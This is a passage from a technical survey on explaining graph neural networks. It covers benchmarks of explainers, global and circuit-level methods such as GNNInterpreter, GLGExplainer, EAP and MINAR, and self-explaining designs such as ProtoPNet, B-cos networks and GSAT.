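*Measuring What Matters* (Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues, July 2026) compares eight explainers without needing planted patterns. It tests them on two-layer GCNs and GATs across ten tasks, with one node-prediction task and one edge-prediction task for each of five datasets. The study generated about two million explanations. Most must be repeats, since 100 predictions per task, two networks and eight explainers make only 16,000 different cases. The repeats measure stability, meaning how similar an explainer's results are when it runs again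 on the same input.

Their measure of faithfulness is pertinence. A program deletes edges in the explainer's order until the prediction changes, with a limit of 100, and compares the output after each deletion with the output for a random order. Pertinence is the share of steps at which the explainer's order has lowered the output further, averaged over many random orders. A similar procedure scores node features by replacing them with values from another node or edge. These are the results for edges:

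| Explainer | Node classification | Node regression | Edge classification | Edge regression | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.97 | up to 0.03 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.98 | up to 1.3 |
| LRP | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.68 | up to 0.03 |
| Plain gradient | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.59 | up to 0.03 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.60 | up to 2.7 |
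| GraphMask | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.38 | up to 12.4 |

Gradient times input was almost as good as integrated gradients and much faster, so Nerini and colleagues recommend it as the default. An edge that is present has a value of 1, so for edges this method gives the gradient with its sign. The plain gradient method probably did worse because it usually discards the sign. It therefore also gives high ranks to edges that count against the prediction, and deleting those edges raises the output.

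Deconvolution and guided backpropagation came within 0.02 of gradient times input on edges. They differ from the gradient only in how they treat ReLU, and these networks have a single nonlinear step between their two layers, so the result doesn't show that they are reliable in deeper networks.

GNNExplainer did much better on node features than on edges. For node classification, its pertinence on features was 0.90, against 0.94 for gradient times input. Nerini and colleagues attribute the weakness of the mask methods to their lacking access to the network's internals, but GNNExplainer does use the network's gradients to train its mask. A more likely reason is that it looks for edges that preserve the prediction, whereas pertinence measures the effect of deleting them. Its masks can also give strong and weak evidence nearly the same value, which makes the order of deletion almost arbitrary.

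#### Ties

A pertinence below 0.5 doesn't necessarily mean that a ranking is worse than random, because the measure counts ties as failures. For dinitrobenzene, for example, the fastest way to change the prediction is to delete one N–O bond from each nitro group. After the first deletion, the output is still 1, as it is for any random order, so this tie counts as a failure. After the second deletion, the output is 0 for the ideal order and still 1 for 94% of random orders. Even the best possible explanation therefore has a pertinence of only 0.47. Counting each tie as half a success would raise it to 0.73.

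#### What the benchmark leaves out

Nerini and colleagues included only explainers that work for both nodes and edges, handle both classification and regression, score both features and edges, and have an open-source licence. This excluded PGExplainer, SubgraphX and GNN-LRP, among others. Gradient times input therefore did best in a comparison that lacked several of the main methods designed for graphs. The benchmark also includes no predictions about whole graphs, such as a molecule's toxicity.

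### How earlier comparisons fit in

Other comparisons favour different methods:

| Comparison | Predictions about | Test | Best methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GraphFramEx* | Nodes | Characterization score on real data | Plain gradient |
| Li and colleagues | Nodes in citation networks | Smallest subgraph that keeps the probability close to the original | GraphMask |
| *GInX-Eval* | Whole graphs | Accuracy after fine-tuning | GNNExplainer and several others, with gradients near random |
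| Nerini and colleagues | Nodes and edges | Deletion order compared with random orders | Integrated gradients, gradient × input |

The type of prediction may explain part of the conflict over gradients, because gradients are less reliable for edges in networks that label whole graphs. It can't explain all of it, since integrated gradients and occlusion also did badly in GInX-Eval, and neither relies on the gradient at a single point. Another possible cause is that this test separated random and true explanations only weakly.

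The conflict over GraphMask is harder to explain. Li and colleagues compared it only with GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, and they fitted it to each prediction separately, which its developers had warned against. But they used some of the same architectures and one of the same citation networks as Nerini and colleagues. GraphMask usually led on Fid+ as well, so the difference between preserving a prediction and breaking it doesn't fully explain the conflict.

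Nerini and colleagues see their result as consistent with GraphXAI, an earlier benchmark that generates graphs with planted explanations. Neither their study nor GInX-Eval covers many architectures. Longa, Azzolin and colleagues (2022) criticised earlier comparisons for the same limitation in *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*. They tested ten explainers on eight architectures and six datasets, with predictions about both nodes and whole graphs. Because studies vary so much, a published ranking can suggest which explainers to try, but users still need to test them on their own network.

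### Choosing a method

1. **Decide what the explanation is for.** To find evidence that would have been enough for the prediction, judge explanations by Fid-. To find what the prediction depends on, use Fid+. Delete edges for questions about the data and silence messages for questions about the network's computation. If the question doesn't settle this, do both. Keep the output and the unit of removal the same for every explainer.
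2. **Start with gradient times input.** It takes one backward pass and gives the same result every time. For whole-graph predictions, use edge integrated gradients or remove edges one at a time, and test the result especially carefully.
3. **Compare it with random rankings of the same size.** Most explainers beat random edge scores on fidelity when Yuan and colleagues tried this, but DeepLIFT did not do so consistently. Report ties separately. For node predictions, also include a ranking by distance from the target, since an explainer that can't beat it may have found nothing specific to the network. Nerini and colleagues recommend at least 50 to 100 predictions for a first assessment and 200 or more before deployment.
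4. **Repeat over seeds.** Run GNNExplainer and other methods with random starting points at least five times on each prediction. If the conclusion is about an architecture or a dataset and not one particular network, retrain the GNN with several seeds too.
5. **Use a slower explainer only for something the gradient can't provide,** such as a connected subgraph, the smallest change that alters the prediction, or the path a message took. Then run the GNN on the final subgraph. When Himmelhuber and colleagues cut GNNExplainer's results down to six edges, the size of a house, the predicted label changed for 66% of the nodes at the top of a house.

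## Describing what a GNN has learned as a whole

A chemist who wants to know what a GNN generally associates with toxicity could search hundreds of explanation subgraphs for a pattern. Global methods are meant to shorten this work by generating a typical graph for each class, condensing many local explanations into one rule, or examining the network's channels and weights.

### Generating a graph for a class

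Feature visualisation creates an image that strongly activates a channel. The equivalent for a GNN is a graph that the network assigns to a chosen class with high probability. Plain gradient ascent can't build this graph because each edge is either present or absent.

*XGNN* (2020) uses reinforcement learning instead, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. A second GNN, the generator, starts from a single node, such as a carbon atom. It adds one edge at a time, either between two existing nodes or to a new one. If a step produces the graph $G$, its reward is

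$$R = \Big(p_c(G) - \frac{1}{\ell}\Big) + \frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(p_c(G_i) - \frac{1}{\ell}\Big) + \lambda_2 R_{\text{rules}}$$

Here $p_c$ is the probability of the chosen class and $\ell$ is the number of classes, so with two classes a probability of 0.8 gives a first term of 0.3. For the second term, the generator finishes the partial graph $m$ times and averages the results. The third term penalises graphs that break rules, such as those containing an atom with too many bonds. If the total is negative, the program undoes the step.

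XGNN generated graphs for a network that separates graphs with cycles from graphs without. All of its "cyclic" graphs contained cycles, and none of its "acyclic" ones did. For a network trained on mutagenic molecules, it generated carbon rings and nitro groups for "mutagenic" and a lot of chlorine for "non-mutagenic". But some of its "mutagenic" graphs also contained chlorine, which the paper suggests is due to a limitation of the network. It may equally be due to a limitation of the method, since a generated graph is only one combination that gets a high probability, and its parts may not have the same effect in other graphs.

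Wang and Shen (2022), in *GNNInterpreter*, learn a probability for every possible edge and node type. They use the same smooth sampling formula as PGExplainer, so gradient ascent works. The objective is the average, over sampled graphs, of

$$S_c(G) + \mu \cos(h_G, \bar{h}_c)$$

where $S_c$ is the class logit, $h_G$ is the vector that the readout produces and $\bar{h}_c$ is the average of that vector over the training graphs of the class. The second term keeps the generated graphs similar to real ones without hand-written rules. When Wang and Shen left it out for the mutagenic class, the logit rose well above its usual value, but the graphs no longer contained any nitro groups.

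GNNInterpreter took 12 seconds per class on the molecules, compared with 128 for XGNN. Wang and Shen could not reproduce XGNN's results on cycles, and they got no acceptable graphs from it on two of their own datasets. They also compared the class probability of the graphs each method generated, but this is a weak measure of how informative the graphs are, because both methods maximise the class score.

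The network gave the graph for "non-mutagenic" a probability of 1, but the graph had no distinctive pattern. The network probably treats this class as the default when it finds no evidence that a molecule is mutagenic. If so, a non-mutagenic molecule would contain no pattern for a local explainer to find.

#### Eight decoys

Wang and Shen trained a GCN to recognise four small patterns of coloured nodes, and it reached a test accuracy of 99.6%. One pattern, House-X, is a five-node house with both diagonals drawn in its square. The graphs that GNNInterpreter generated for this class did not contain the pattern, yet the network gave them a probability of 1 of belonging to the class. They matched House-X only in local structure, with nodes of certain colours having the right number of neighbours in the right colours.

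Wang and Shen then drew eight other patterns that fit this description and attached each one to 5,000 graphs. The network classified between 55% and 88% of these graphs as House-X, depending on the pattern, compared with 99.8% for graphs with the real House-X. The network had therefore learned a partly correct cue, and the test set contained too few misleading patterns to expose it. The gap in the percentages also shows that the network must use something beyond the neighbour counts. The generated graphs only suggested the hypothesis, so anyone who uses such a method should also plan to test it with patterns like these.

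### Combining local explanations into a rule

A single generated graph can't express a rule such as "a house or a wheel, but not both". GLGExplainer, from Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2022), in *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts*, builds a logical formula from local explanations:

1. Run PGExplainer on every graph and keep the edges above a threshold. This usually leaves several separate pieces.
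2. Convert each piece into a vector with a second GNN, and assign it to the nearest of a few learned prototypes. Each prototype stands for a group of similar pieces, such as nitro groups.
3. List which prototypes occur in each graph, and train a small network to reproduce the original GNN's predictions from these lists. Its design makes it possible to read off a formula.

In one test, the graphs contained a house, a grid, a wheel or some combination, and the positive class consisted of graphs with exactly two of the three shapes. GLGExplainer's logic network matched the GNN's predictions on 96% of test graphs. Its formula put graphs with all three shapes in the positive class, reproducing an error by the GNN, which had misclassified every training graph of that kind. Test accuracy could not have revealed this error because the test set contained no such graphs.

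For mutagenic molecules, the formula amounted to "contains a nitro group". It matched only 81% of the GNN's predictions, so roughly one in five depends on something the formula leaves out.

GLGExplainer inherits the weaknesses of its local explainer. A fragment that PGExplainer never selects can't appear in the formula. The result also depends on the threshold for keeping edges. For the molecules, Azzolin and colleagues chose the threshold that best recovered the known substructures, which isn't possible for a new problem where the substructures are unknown. On the other datasets, they cut the ranked list of edges where the score first dropped by at least 40%. They suggest treating low agreement between the formula and the GNN as a warning that the local explanations are poor.

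The formula also records whether a piece occurs but not how often. This could matter for molecules, since GNNInterpreter's graph for the mutagenic class contained five nitro groups. High agreement also doesn't prove that the GNN uses the rule. If two fragments nearly always occur together, a formula with either one will fit about equally well. *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) raises this risk of spurious patterns for all class-level explanations made after training.

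### What single channels respond to

Xuanyuan, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis*, adapted Network Dissection to graphs. They start from simple properties of a node, such as "is nitrogen" or "is next to oxygen", and combine them with "and", "or" and "not". For each channel, a search keeps the ten best combinations at each length. The score of a concept is

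$$\mathrm{IoU} \times \frac{\text{activation on nodes that fit the concept}}{\text{total activation}}$$

Suppose a channel is strongly active on 10 nodes, the concept fits 10 nodes, and 8 nodes are in both sets. The IoU is 8/12 ≈ 0.67. If those 8 nodes carry 90% of the channel's activation, the score is 0.6.

A three-layer GIN trained on mutagenic molecules had channels for nitro groups and for carbon rings. In a network that sorts film casts by genre, many channels had a perfect score because they depended only on how many neighbours a node had. One was active on nodes with at most seven neighbours and counted towards "action", while another was active on nodes with at most five and counted towards "romance".

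The carbon-ring channels had larger weights in the final layer than the nitro channels. Harmless molecules also contain carbon rings, so the larger weights don't make rings better evidence than nitro groups.

At least three channels in the same network detected nitro groups, so deleting one of them reveals little. The channels that did most to separate the classes typically scored around 0.5, so the simple descriptions fit them only partly. The molecule network's channels were also much easier to describe after 100 passes through the data than after 400, although its test accuracy was the same.

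### Superposition in GNNs

When a channel has no simple description, it may be carrying several features at once. Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò (2025), in *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks*, studied this on two synthetic datasets where they knew which features a network needed:

- **Pairwise.** Each graph is a chain of 20 nodes, and each node has one of 16 types or none. The network has to report every type that occurs on two adjacent nodes.
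- **Conjunction.** Graphs contain cycles of three to six nodes. Label A requires a triangle and a hexagon, and label B a square and a pentagon. The only node feature is the number of neighbours. (Each cycle joins the rest of the graph at one node, which has extra neighbours, so a message-passing network can tell the lengths apart.)

To find a feature's direction at the nodes, they train a linear classifier to detect it from the node states. They then estimate how many independent directions the features occupy. With the singular values of the matrix of directions scaled to add up to 1, as $p_i$, the effective rank is

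$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big)$$

If triangles and squares share one direction, and pentagons and hexagons share another at right angles to it, two of the four $p_i$ are ½ and the other two are 0. The effective rank is then 2, so there are two features per direction. A second measure compares the angles between features with the angles between random directions.

#### Width

On the pairwise task, Pertl and colleagues varied the number of channels in the last layer and trained 16 networks for each setting. As the layer grew, overlap fell, rose near 16 channels (one for each type), and then fell again. They suggest that around this point the network uses extra capacity to form new features, and only later to spread them out.

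In wide networks, the features in the pooled graph vector were almost perfectly separated, but those in the node states often overlapped at least as much as random directions. Extra width therefore does not guarantee that a user can interpret a GNN's node channels one at a time.

#### Cycles of similar length

The conjunction networks had 16 channels for only four cycle lengths, but the features still overlapped. Triangles usually shared a direction with squares, and pentagons with hexagons. This happened even in networks with perfect test accuracy.

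The explanation lies in message passing. Leaving out the nonlinear steps, the node states after $L$ layers are

$$H \approx \sum_{k=0}^{L} \tilde{A}^k X\,\Theta_k$$

where $X$ holds the node features, $\tilde{A}$ is the normalised table of connections and $\Theta_k$ contains learned weights. The power $\tilde{A}^k$ collects information along walks of $k$ steps. These networks have three layers, and a three-step walk can go all the way round a triangle but nothing longer. The detectors have to work from the same few short walks, which look alike in cycles of similar length.

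The readout then regroups the features to suit the labels. In GIN, triangles ended up aligned with hexagons, the other half of label A.

#### Max pooling

Max pooling keeps only each channel's largest value over all nodes. If one channel carried two cycle lengths, the stronger would hide the weaker, so the network has a reason to separate them. Pertl and colleagues trained each architecture 250 times and counted the runs in which at least one pair of features pointed in nearly the same or opposite directions (an absolute cosine similarity above 0.9):

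| Architecture | Node features, mean pooling | Node features, max pooling | Graph features, mean pooling | Graph features, max pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 87.8% | 78.8% | 44.9% | 20.2% |
| GIN | 44.4% | 41.2% | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| GAT | 64.1% | 63.0% | 10.0% | 12.2% |

Pertl and colleagues conclude that max pooling reduces sharing at the nodes in all three architectures. The drop is clear for GCN, but for GIN and GAT it is small enough to be due to chance. Sharing in the graph vector rose for GIN. Max pooling is therefore worth trying with a GCN, but it doesn't remove superposition.

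### Activation patching and its approximations

Descriptions of channels leave out how the network computes its answer. Researchers who look for circuits in language models often use activation patching. They run the network on a clean input $x$ and on a corrupted input $x'$ that lacks the information of interest. They then repeat the clean run with the signal $e$ on one internal connection replaced by its value $e'$ from the corrupted run, and record the change in some measure $L$ of the output:

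$$\Delta L = L(x \text{ with } e \to e') - L(x)$$

This is a direct intervention, but it takes a separate run for every connection. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the change from the gradient:

$$\mathrm{EAP} = (e' - e)^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial e}$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score all connections. The method is in effect gradient times input applied inside the network, with the corrupted run as the baseline. It has the same saturation problem, so a connection with a zero gradient scores 0 even if patching it would change the output.

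EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient over $m$ inputs between the corrupted and the clean one:

$$\text{EAP-IG} = (e' - e)^\top\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L}{\partial e}\bigg|_{x' + \frac{k}{m}(x - x')}$$

This reduces the saturation problem, as integrated gradients does for pixels, but takes about $m$ times as long as EAP.

Syed and colleagues found that EAP recovered hand-mapped circuits in language models better than an earlier automatic method on two of three tasks. But on the one small model where they compared EAP's scores with real patching, the match was weak ($R^2 = 0.27$). *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) showed that such inaccurate scores can lead to unfaithful circuits. On one task, the smallest EAP circuit with at least 90% of the known circuit's units had a faithfulness of 0%. On another, EAP probably missed one crucial connection, while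 the EAP-IG circuit worked well. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction. Whichever version they use, researchers should test the final circuit by running it alone.

### MINAR: circuits in a GNN

He, Jenne and colleagues (2026), in *MINAR*, brought these methods to GNNs, as far as they know for the first time. A GNN uses the same units at every node, so one connection gets a separate score at each node of the input graph. MINAR takes the mean:

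$$\mathrm{score}(i \to j) = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V} \mathrm{EAP}_v(i \to j)$$

Scores of 3, 1 and −1 at three nodes average to 1. MINAR then averages over many graphs and drops the sign. Because it drops the sign only at the end, positive and negative scores can cancel, and a connection that raises $L$ at some nodes and lowers it equally at others would look unused.

The corrupted graph has the same nodes and edges as the clean one but different features, so that each activation has a counterpart.

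MINAR builds a circuit from whole paths, because keeping only the highest-scoring connections can leave pieces that lead nowhere. It takes the highest-scoring connection not yet in the circuit and adds the input-to-output path through it that has the highest total score. It repeats this a chosen number of times. Every circuit is therefore connected and can run as a network by itself.

#### Ten connections out of 18,240

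He and colleagues first studied a GNN that computes shortest distances from a source node. The Bellman-Ford algorithm does this by repeatedly updating each node's distance:

$$d_v \leftarrow \min_{u}\,(d_u + w_{uv})$$

where $w_{uv}$ is the length of the edge from $u$ to $v$, and each node also counts as its own neighbour at distance 0. On a path of three nodes with edges of length 2 and 3, the distances start at 0, 1000 and 1000, where 1000 stands for "not reached". They become 0, 2, 1000 after one step and 0, 2, 5 after two.

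The GNN has two layers, one for each step. Each layer takes the minimum over its messages, so the network only has to learn the addition. He and colleagues trained it on a few graphs of up to six nodes, with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero, and tested it on 300 graphs of up to 200 nodes. To corrupt an input, they set all edge lengths to zero and swapped the starting values, giving the source 1000 and all other nodes 0.

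MINAR reduced the network's 18,240 connections to 10, the theoretical minimum. This circuit alone had a test loss of 0.0545, slightly better than the full network's 0.0578. With the circuit removed, the loss rose to about 21,871. Four more training runs produced circuits that did the same thing with different units.

This is about as complete as an explanation of a trained network can be, but it is a weak test of patching, because ranking the connections by the size of their weights found the same ten. The penalty had left few others that mattered.

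The full network already did well on the test graphs after about 1,000 passes through the training data, but the circuit still needed 73 connections. It needed 31 after 2,000 passes and 10 after 3,000. Longer training made this network simpler, whereas Xuanyuan and colleagues found the opposite for their channels. The penalty on weights is a likely reason for the difference.

#### A shortcut that the test set missed

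He and colleagues then trained one network to predict both the distances and whether each node can be reached from the source within two steps. The network classified every test node correctly on the second task. The standard method for that task is breadth-first search, which passes a "reached" mark from node to node, and the input included a mark on the source so that the network could use this method.

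MINAR found a circuit of 11 connections for both tasks, almost identical to the earlier one. The reachability output was simply

$$-0.2927\,d + 2.6463$$

where $d$ is the network's internal value for the distance. The output is positive when $d$ is below about 9, so the network labels a node as reachable if its distance is small enough. Nodes that two steps don't reach keep a value derived from the starting 1000, which is why the shortcut worked on every test graph. A graph with very long edges would presumably defeat it. The 11 connections alone got 98.3% of the nodes right, so the rest of the network still contributes a little.

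#### How far this is from an ordinary GNN

The second case study is closer to ordinary practice. One GNN with 99,712 connections learned seven graph algorithms, with test accuracies from 36% to 98%. Circuits with under 1% of the connections overlapped in a sensible way. The three algorithms that use edge lengths shared many connections, and so did depth-first search and two tasks related to it. But He and colleagues don't read an algorithm off any of these circuits, as they did for Bellman-Ford. By the characterization score, a simpler method that uses the gradient of each weight often did better than EAP and EAP-IG. (The paper's printed formulas for Fid+ and Fid- are the reverse of its own description of them, so anyone who reimplements the test should follow the description.)

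Two of the seven tasks, finding the nodes or edges whose removal would split the graph, depend only on how the graph is connected. MINAR's corrupted graphs keep all the connections and remove only a number that marks each node's position. The scores for these tasks therefore measure how much the network depends on that number, which a correct solution doesn't need. He and colleagues mention that the edges could be changed instead, but then the activations from the original and corrupted graphs don't line up as neatly.

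A GNN that predicts toxicity is harder to analyze than the Bellman-Ford network because its training usually doesn't push weights strongly towards zero, its features may share channels, and there is no textbook algorithm to compare a circuit with. It is also unclear how to corrupt a molecule. Replacing every nitrogen with carbon, for example, would remove the nitro groups but also produce molecules that can't exist.

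## Building CNNs and GNNs that explain themselves

Every method so far tries to work out what a trained network relied on, and tests of these methods often disagree. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argued that nobody should depend on such explanations in areas like medicine and criminal justice. She argued that explaining black boxes perpetuates bad practice, and that models should instead be designed to be interpretable from the start.

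Making a network compute its prediction from its explanation can make the explanation faithful, but this depends on the design. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* that adding a module that outputs contributions doesn't make those contributions meaningful, because without further constraints they can reflect spurious correlations.

### Prototype parts

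ProtoPNet, from Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, classifies an image by comparing its parts with parts of training images:

1. A CNN turns a 224×224 photo into a 7×7 grid with one vector at each position.
2. The network stores a number of prototypes, which are vectors of the same length. It computes the squared distance $d^2$ between each prototype and each of the 49 vectors, and converts it into a similarity, $\log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant.
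3. It keeps each prototype's highest similarity, and a linear layer turns these values into one logit per class.

With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, a distance of 0.1 gives a similarity of 4.6 and a distance of 1 gives 0.7. If a bird's head matches one sparrow prototype at a distance of 0.1, its wing matches another at a distance of 1, and both prototypes have a weight of 1, together they add 5.3 to the sparrow logit. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives a similar explanation for a clay-colored sparrow, whose head and wing bars resemble those in the prototypes.

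Training adds two terms to the usual loss. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) describes one as pulling some part of every image towards at least one prototype, and the other as pushing images away from the prototypes of other classes. ProtoPNet also ties each prototype to the nearest patch of a training image, so users can see a real picture of it.

Chen and colleagues report that ProtoPNet's accuracy is comparable to that of the same CNN without prototypes. Combining several ProtoPNets brought accuracy close to that of the best networks of the time, but users then have several sets of prototypes to read.

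The explanation is exact only from the similarities onwards. An ordinary CNN computes the vectors being compared, and two patches with similar vectors may not look alike to a person. Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that JPEG compression could change the similarities even when people saw hardly any difference. Two heads may also match because of their colour when the viewer assumes they match because of the shape of the beak. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) addresses this by changing an image's colour, texture or shape and measuring how far the similarity falls, which is in effect a post hoc explanation of a self-explaining network.

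The location is also uncertain. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) describes the heat map as a 7×7 grid stretched to the size of the photo, so it is as imprecise as a class activation map.

### Concept bottlenecks

In a concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, a CNN first predicts a score for each concept on a human-written list, such as "wing bars" or "hooked beak" for identifying birds. A small classifier then predicts the species from these scores alone. A user can correct a wrong score and watch the prediction change. The model needs concept labels for its training images, and accuracy drops if the list omits a concept the task requires.

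A concept score can carry more information than whether the concept is present. Suppose two species both have wing bars, and the CNN gives a wing-bar score of 0.9 to one and 0.8 to the other. Both scores are correct, since both round to "present". But a classifier that computes 10 × (score − 0.85) gets 0.5 for the first species and −0.5 for the second, which separates them perfectly. The explanation "it has wing bars" is true of both species, so it can't be the reason the classifier tells them apart.

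Leakage occurs when concept scores carry information about the label beyond the concepts they represent. Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated it in 2021 with two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on images of other digits. Neither concept was present, yet the scores predicted better than chance whether the digit was odd or even. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 before passing it to the classifier prevents leakage through the scores' exact values, but lowers accuracy somewhat. Rounding a trained model's scores and measuring the drop in accuracy is a quick check for leakage.

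A concept can also come to represent something other than what it is named for. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) cite evidence in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* that concept bottlenecks learn such shortcuts, and note that the only fully reliable remedy so far is for people to label the concepts densely.

### B-cos networks

Prototypes and concepts leave most of the CNN unexplained. B-cos networks, which Böhle, Fritz and Schiele introduced in 2022, change every layer instead. An ordinary unit outputs the product of its weight vector's length, the input's length and the cosine of the angle between them. A B-cos unit scales its weight vector to length 1, written $\hat w$, has no bias, and raises the cosine to a power $B$:

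$$f(x) = \|x\|\,|\cos(x,\hat w)|^{B}\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\cos(x,\hat w)\big) = \underbrace{|\cos(x,\hat w)|^{B-1}\,\hat w}_{\text{weights for this input}} \cdot\, x$$

The input (3, 4) has length 5. A unit with weights (0.6, 0.8) points in the same direction and outputs 5 for any $B$. A unit with weights (1, 0) has a cosine of 0.6 with the input, so it outputs 3 with $B = 1$, 1.8 with $B = 2$ and 1.08 with $B = 3$. With a larger $B$, a unit can respond strongly only if its weights resemble the input, so training pushes the weights towards patterns that occur in the data.

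The right-hand side of the formula is a weighted sum of the inputs. A stack of such layers is also a weighted sum, with weights that depend on the input, so the whole network reduces to one linear map for each image. Multiplying each pixel value by its weight in that map gives contributions that add up exactly to the logit. Image networks of this type also receive an inverted copy of each colour value, so that black pixels are not all zeros and can get a score. (Gradient times input can't give them one.)

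A ReLU network without biases also reduces to one linear map per input, but that map's weights needn't resemble anything in the image.

Even when the contributions sum exactly to the output, an input with a contribution of zero can still affect the output. For the unit with weights (1, 0) and $B = 2$, the first input contributes 1.8 and the second contributes 0. But if the second input changes from 4 to 0, the output rises from 1.8 to 3, because the input vector now points in the same direction as the weights.

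### GNNs that select a subgraph

Most self-explaining GNNs have two parts. An extractor $e$ scores the nodes or edges of the graph $G$ and selects a subgraph, and a classifier $g$ predicts from that subgraph alone:

$$f(G) = g(e(G))$$

The extractor and the classifier train together. *A Survey of Trustworthy Graph Learning* (2022) describes an early version of this design, the graph information bottleneck, whose loss has one term for accurate predictions and another for compressing the graph. Without the second term, the extractor could select the whole graph. The simplest form of compression is a penalty on the subgraph's size, as in SMGNN. The result looks like a post hoc mask, but the classifier has learned to work with masked graphs.

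#### GSAT

GSAT, which Miao, Liu and Li proposed in 2022, limits information with noise. The extractor gives each edge a probability $p$, and during training the edge stays in the graph with that probability. The loss adds a penalty for moving $p$ away from a preset value $r$:

$$\text{prediction loss} + \lambda \sum_{\text{edges}} \Big[\,p\log\frac{p}{r} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-r}\Big]$$

With $r = 0.5$, the penalty is zero for an edge that stays half the time ($p = 0.5$) and log 2 ≈ 0.69 for an edge that always stays ($p = 1$). Suppose a molecule is toxic because of its single nitro group. Losing an N–O bond half the time would ruin many predictions, so raising its $p$ to 1 is worth the penalty. Losing a bond in the carbon ring doesn't affect the prediction, so that bond's $p$ stays at 0.5. The explanation consists of the edges with the highest $p$.

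#### DIR

DIR (Wu et al., 2022) is designed to avoid relying on spurious cues. Suppose that in the training data most houses are attached to trees and most cycles to ladders. A GNN could then recognise the tree instead of the house. DIR's extractor selects part of each graph, and DIR combines that part with the unselected parts of other graphs. It then minimises the average loss over these combinations plus a multiple of the variance of the loss. If the extractor selects the tree, the loss might be 0.1 when the unselected part contains a house and 0.9 when it contains a cycle, a variance of 0.16. If it selects the house, the loss stays about the same whatever the house is combined with.

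DIR keeps the same user-chosen share of every graph, although patterns differ in size. It can also greatly reduce accuracy. When Azzolin, Teso and colleagues trained it on handwritten digits converted to graphs, it averaged 42% accuracy, with large differences between seeds, while GSAT reached 95%.

### B-cos networks on graphs

*B-cos GNNs* (Groß, Solanki and Wolf, 2026) doesn't use the extractor. It replaces the small neural network in each layer of a GIN with B-cos units. Because a GIN sums its messages, the whole network still reduces to one linear map for any given input, so the prediction splits exactly into contributions from each node feature. One forward and one backward pass compute all the contributions.

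The cost in accuracy varies. These are F1 scores, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, with $B = 2$:

| Task | Ordinary GIN | B-cos GIN | GSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns in random graphs | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Compounds active against lung cancer | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Compounds that inhibit HIV | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

(Groß and colleagues could not reproduce GSAT's published accuracy on every dataset, so its figures may be too low.)

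To score an explanation, they took as many top-scoring nodes as the known pattern contains, then divided the number of nodes found in both sets by the number found in either. If four of the top five nodes belong to a five-node pattern, the score is 4/6 ≈ 0.67. In the second task below, the network had to identify which halogen was on a benzene ring and the relative position of the two halogen atoms, so it needed both node features and graph structure.

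| Task | GNNExplainer | Integrated gradients | GSAT | B-cos GIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House or cycle | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Halogens on a ring | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.91 |

An explanation took about a millisecond, compared with 60 to 80 for integrated gradients and around 300 for GNNExplainer.

As Groß and colleagues acknowledge, these scores measure plausibility. The comparison also involves different networks, because GNNExplainer and integrated gradients explained the ordinary GIN, which may have relied on less of the pattern than the B-cos GIN did. For now the B-cos method works only with sum aggregation and classification, and it gives no scores for edges.

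### What a selected subgraph guarantees

Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) show in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* that the training loss of GSAT and similar extractor designs is lowest exactly when the explanation is the smallest subgraph with the same label as the input graph. They call this a trivial explanation. The result assumes that the network is always right, that the classifier returns the true label for any graph it receives, and that the extractor either selects an edge or doesn't.

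Such explanations can be the same for different networks. Suppose one network checks whether a graph has an edge, and another checks whether every node has one. Both output yes for a triangle, and for both, the smallest subgraph that produces a yes is one edge with its two nodes. A user who saw only that edge couldn't tell which rule the network follows. If a graph has three nodes and a single edge between two of them, the second network outputs no because the third node is isolated. But each of the three nodes is isolated when taken alone, so the explanation may show one of the connected nodes, which had nothing to do with the output.

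Trivial explanations do work for rules of the form "the graph contains this pattern". Under such a rule, adding more of the original graph to the explanation never changes the answer. Many chemical tasks, such as detecting nitro groups, roughly fit this form. Even then, if the pattern occurs twice, as the nitro group does in dinitrobenzene, the explanation shows only one copy.

For other tasks, Azzolin and colleagues propose adding a simple, readable second model to handle rules about node features, so that the subgraph only has to explain structure. This approach matched or outperformed ordinary self-explaining GNNs on the eight datasets they tested.

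### Explanations that only signal the label

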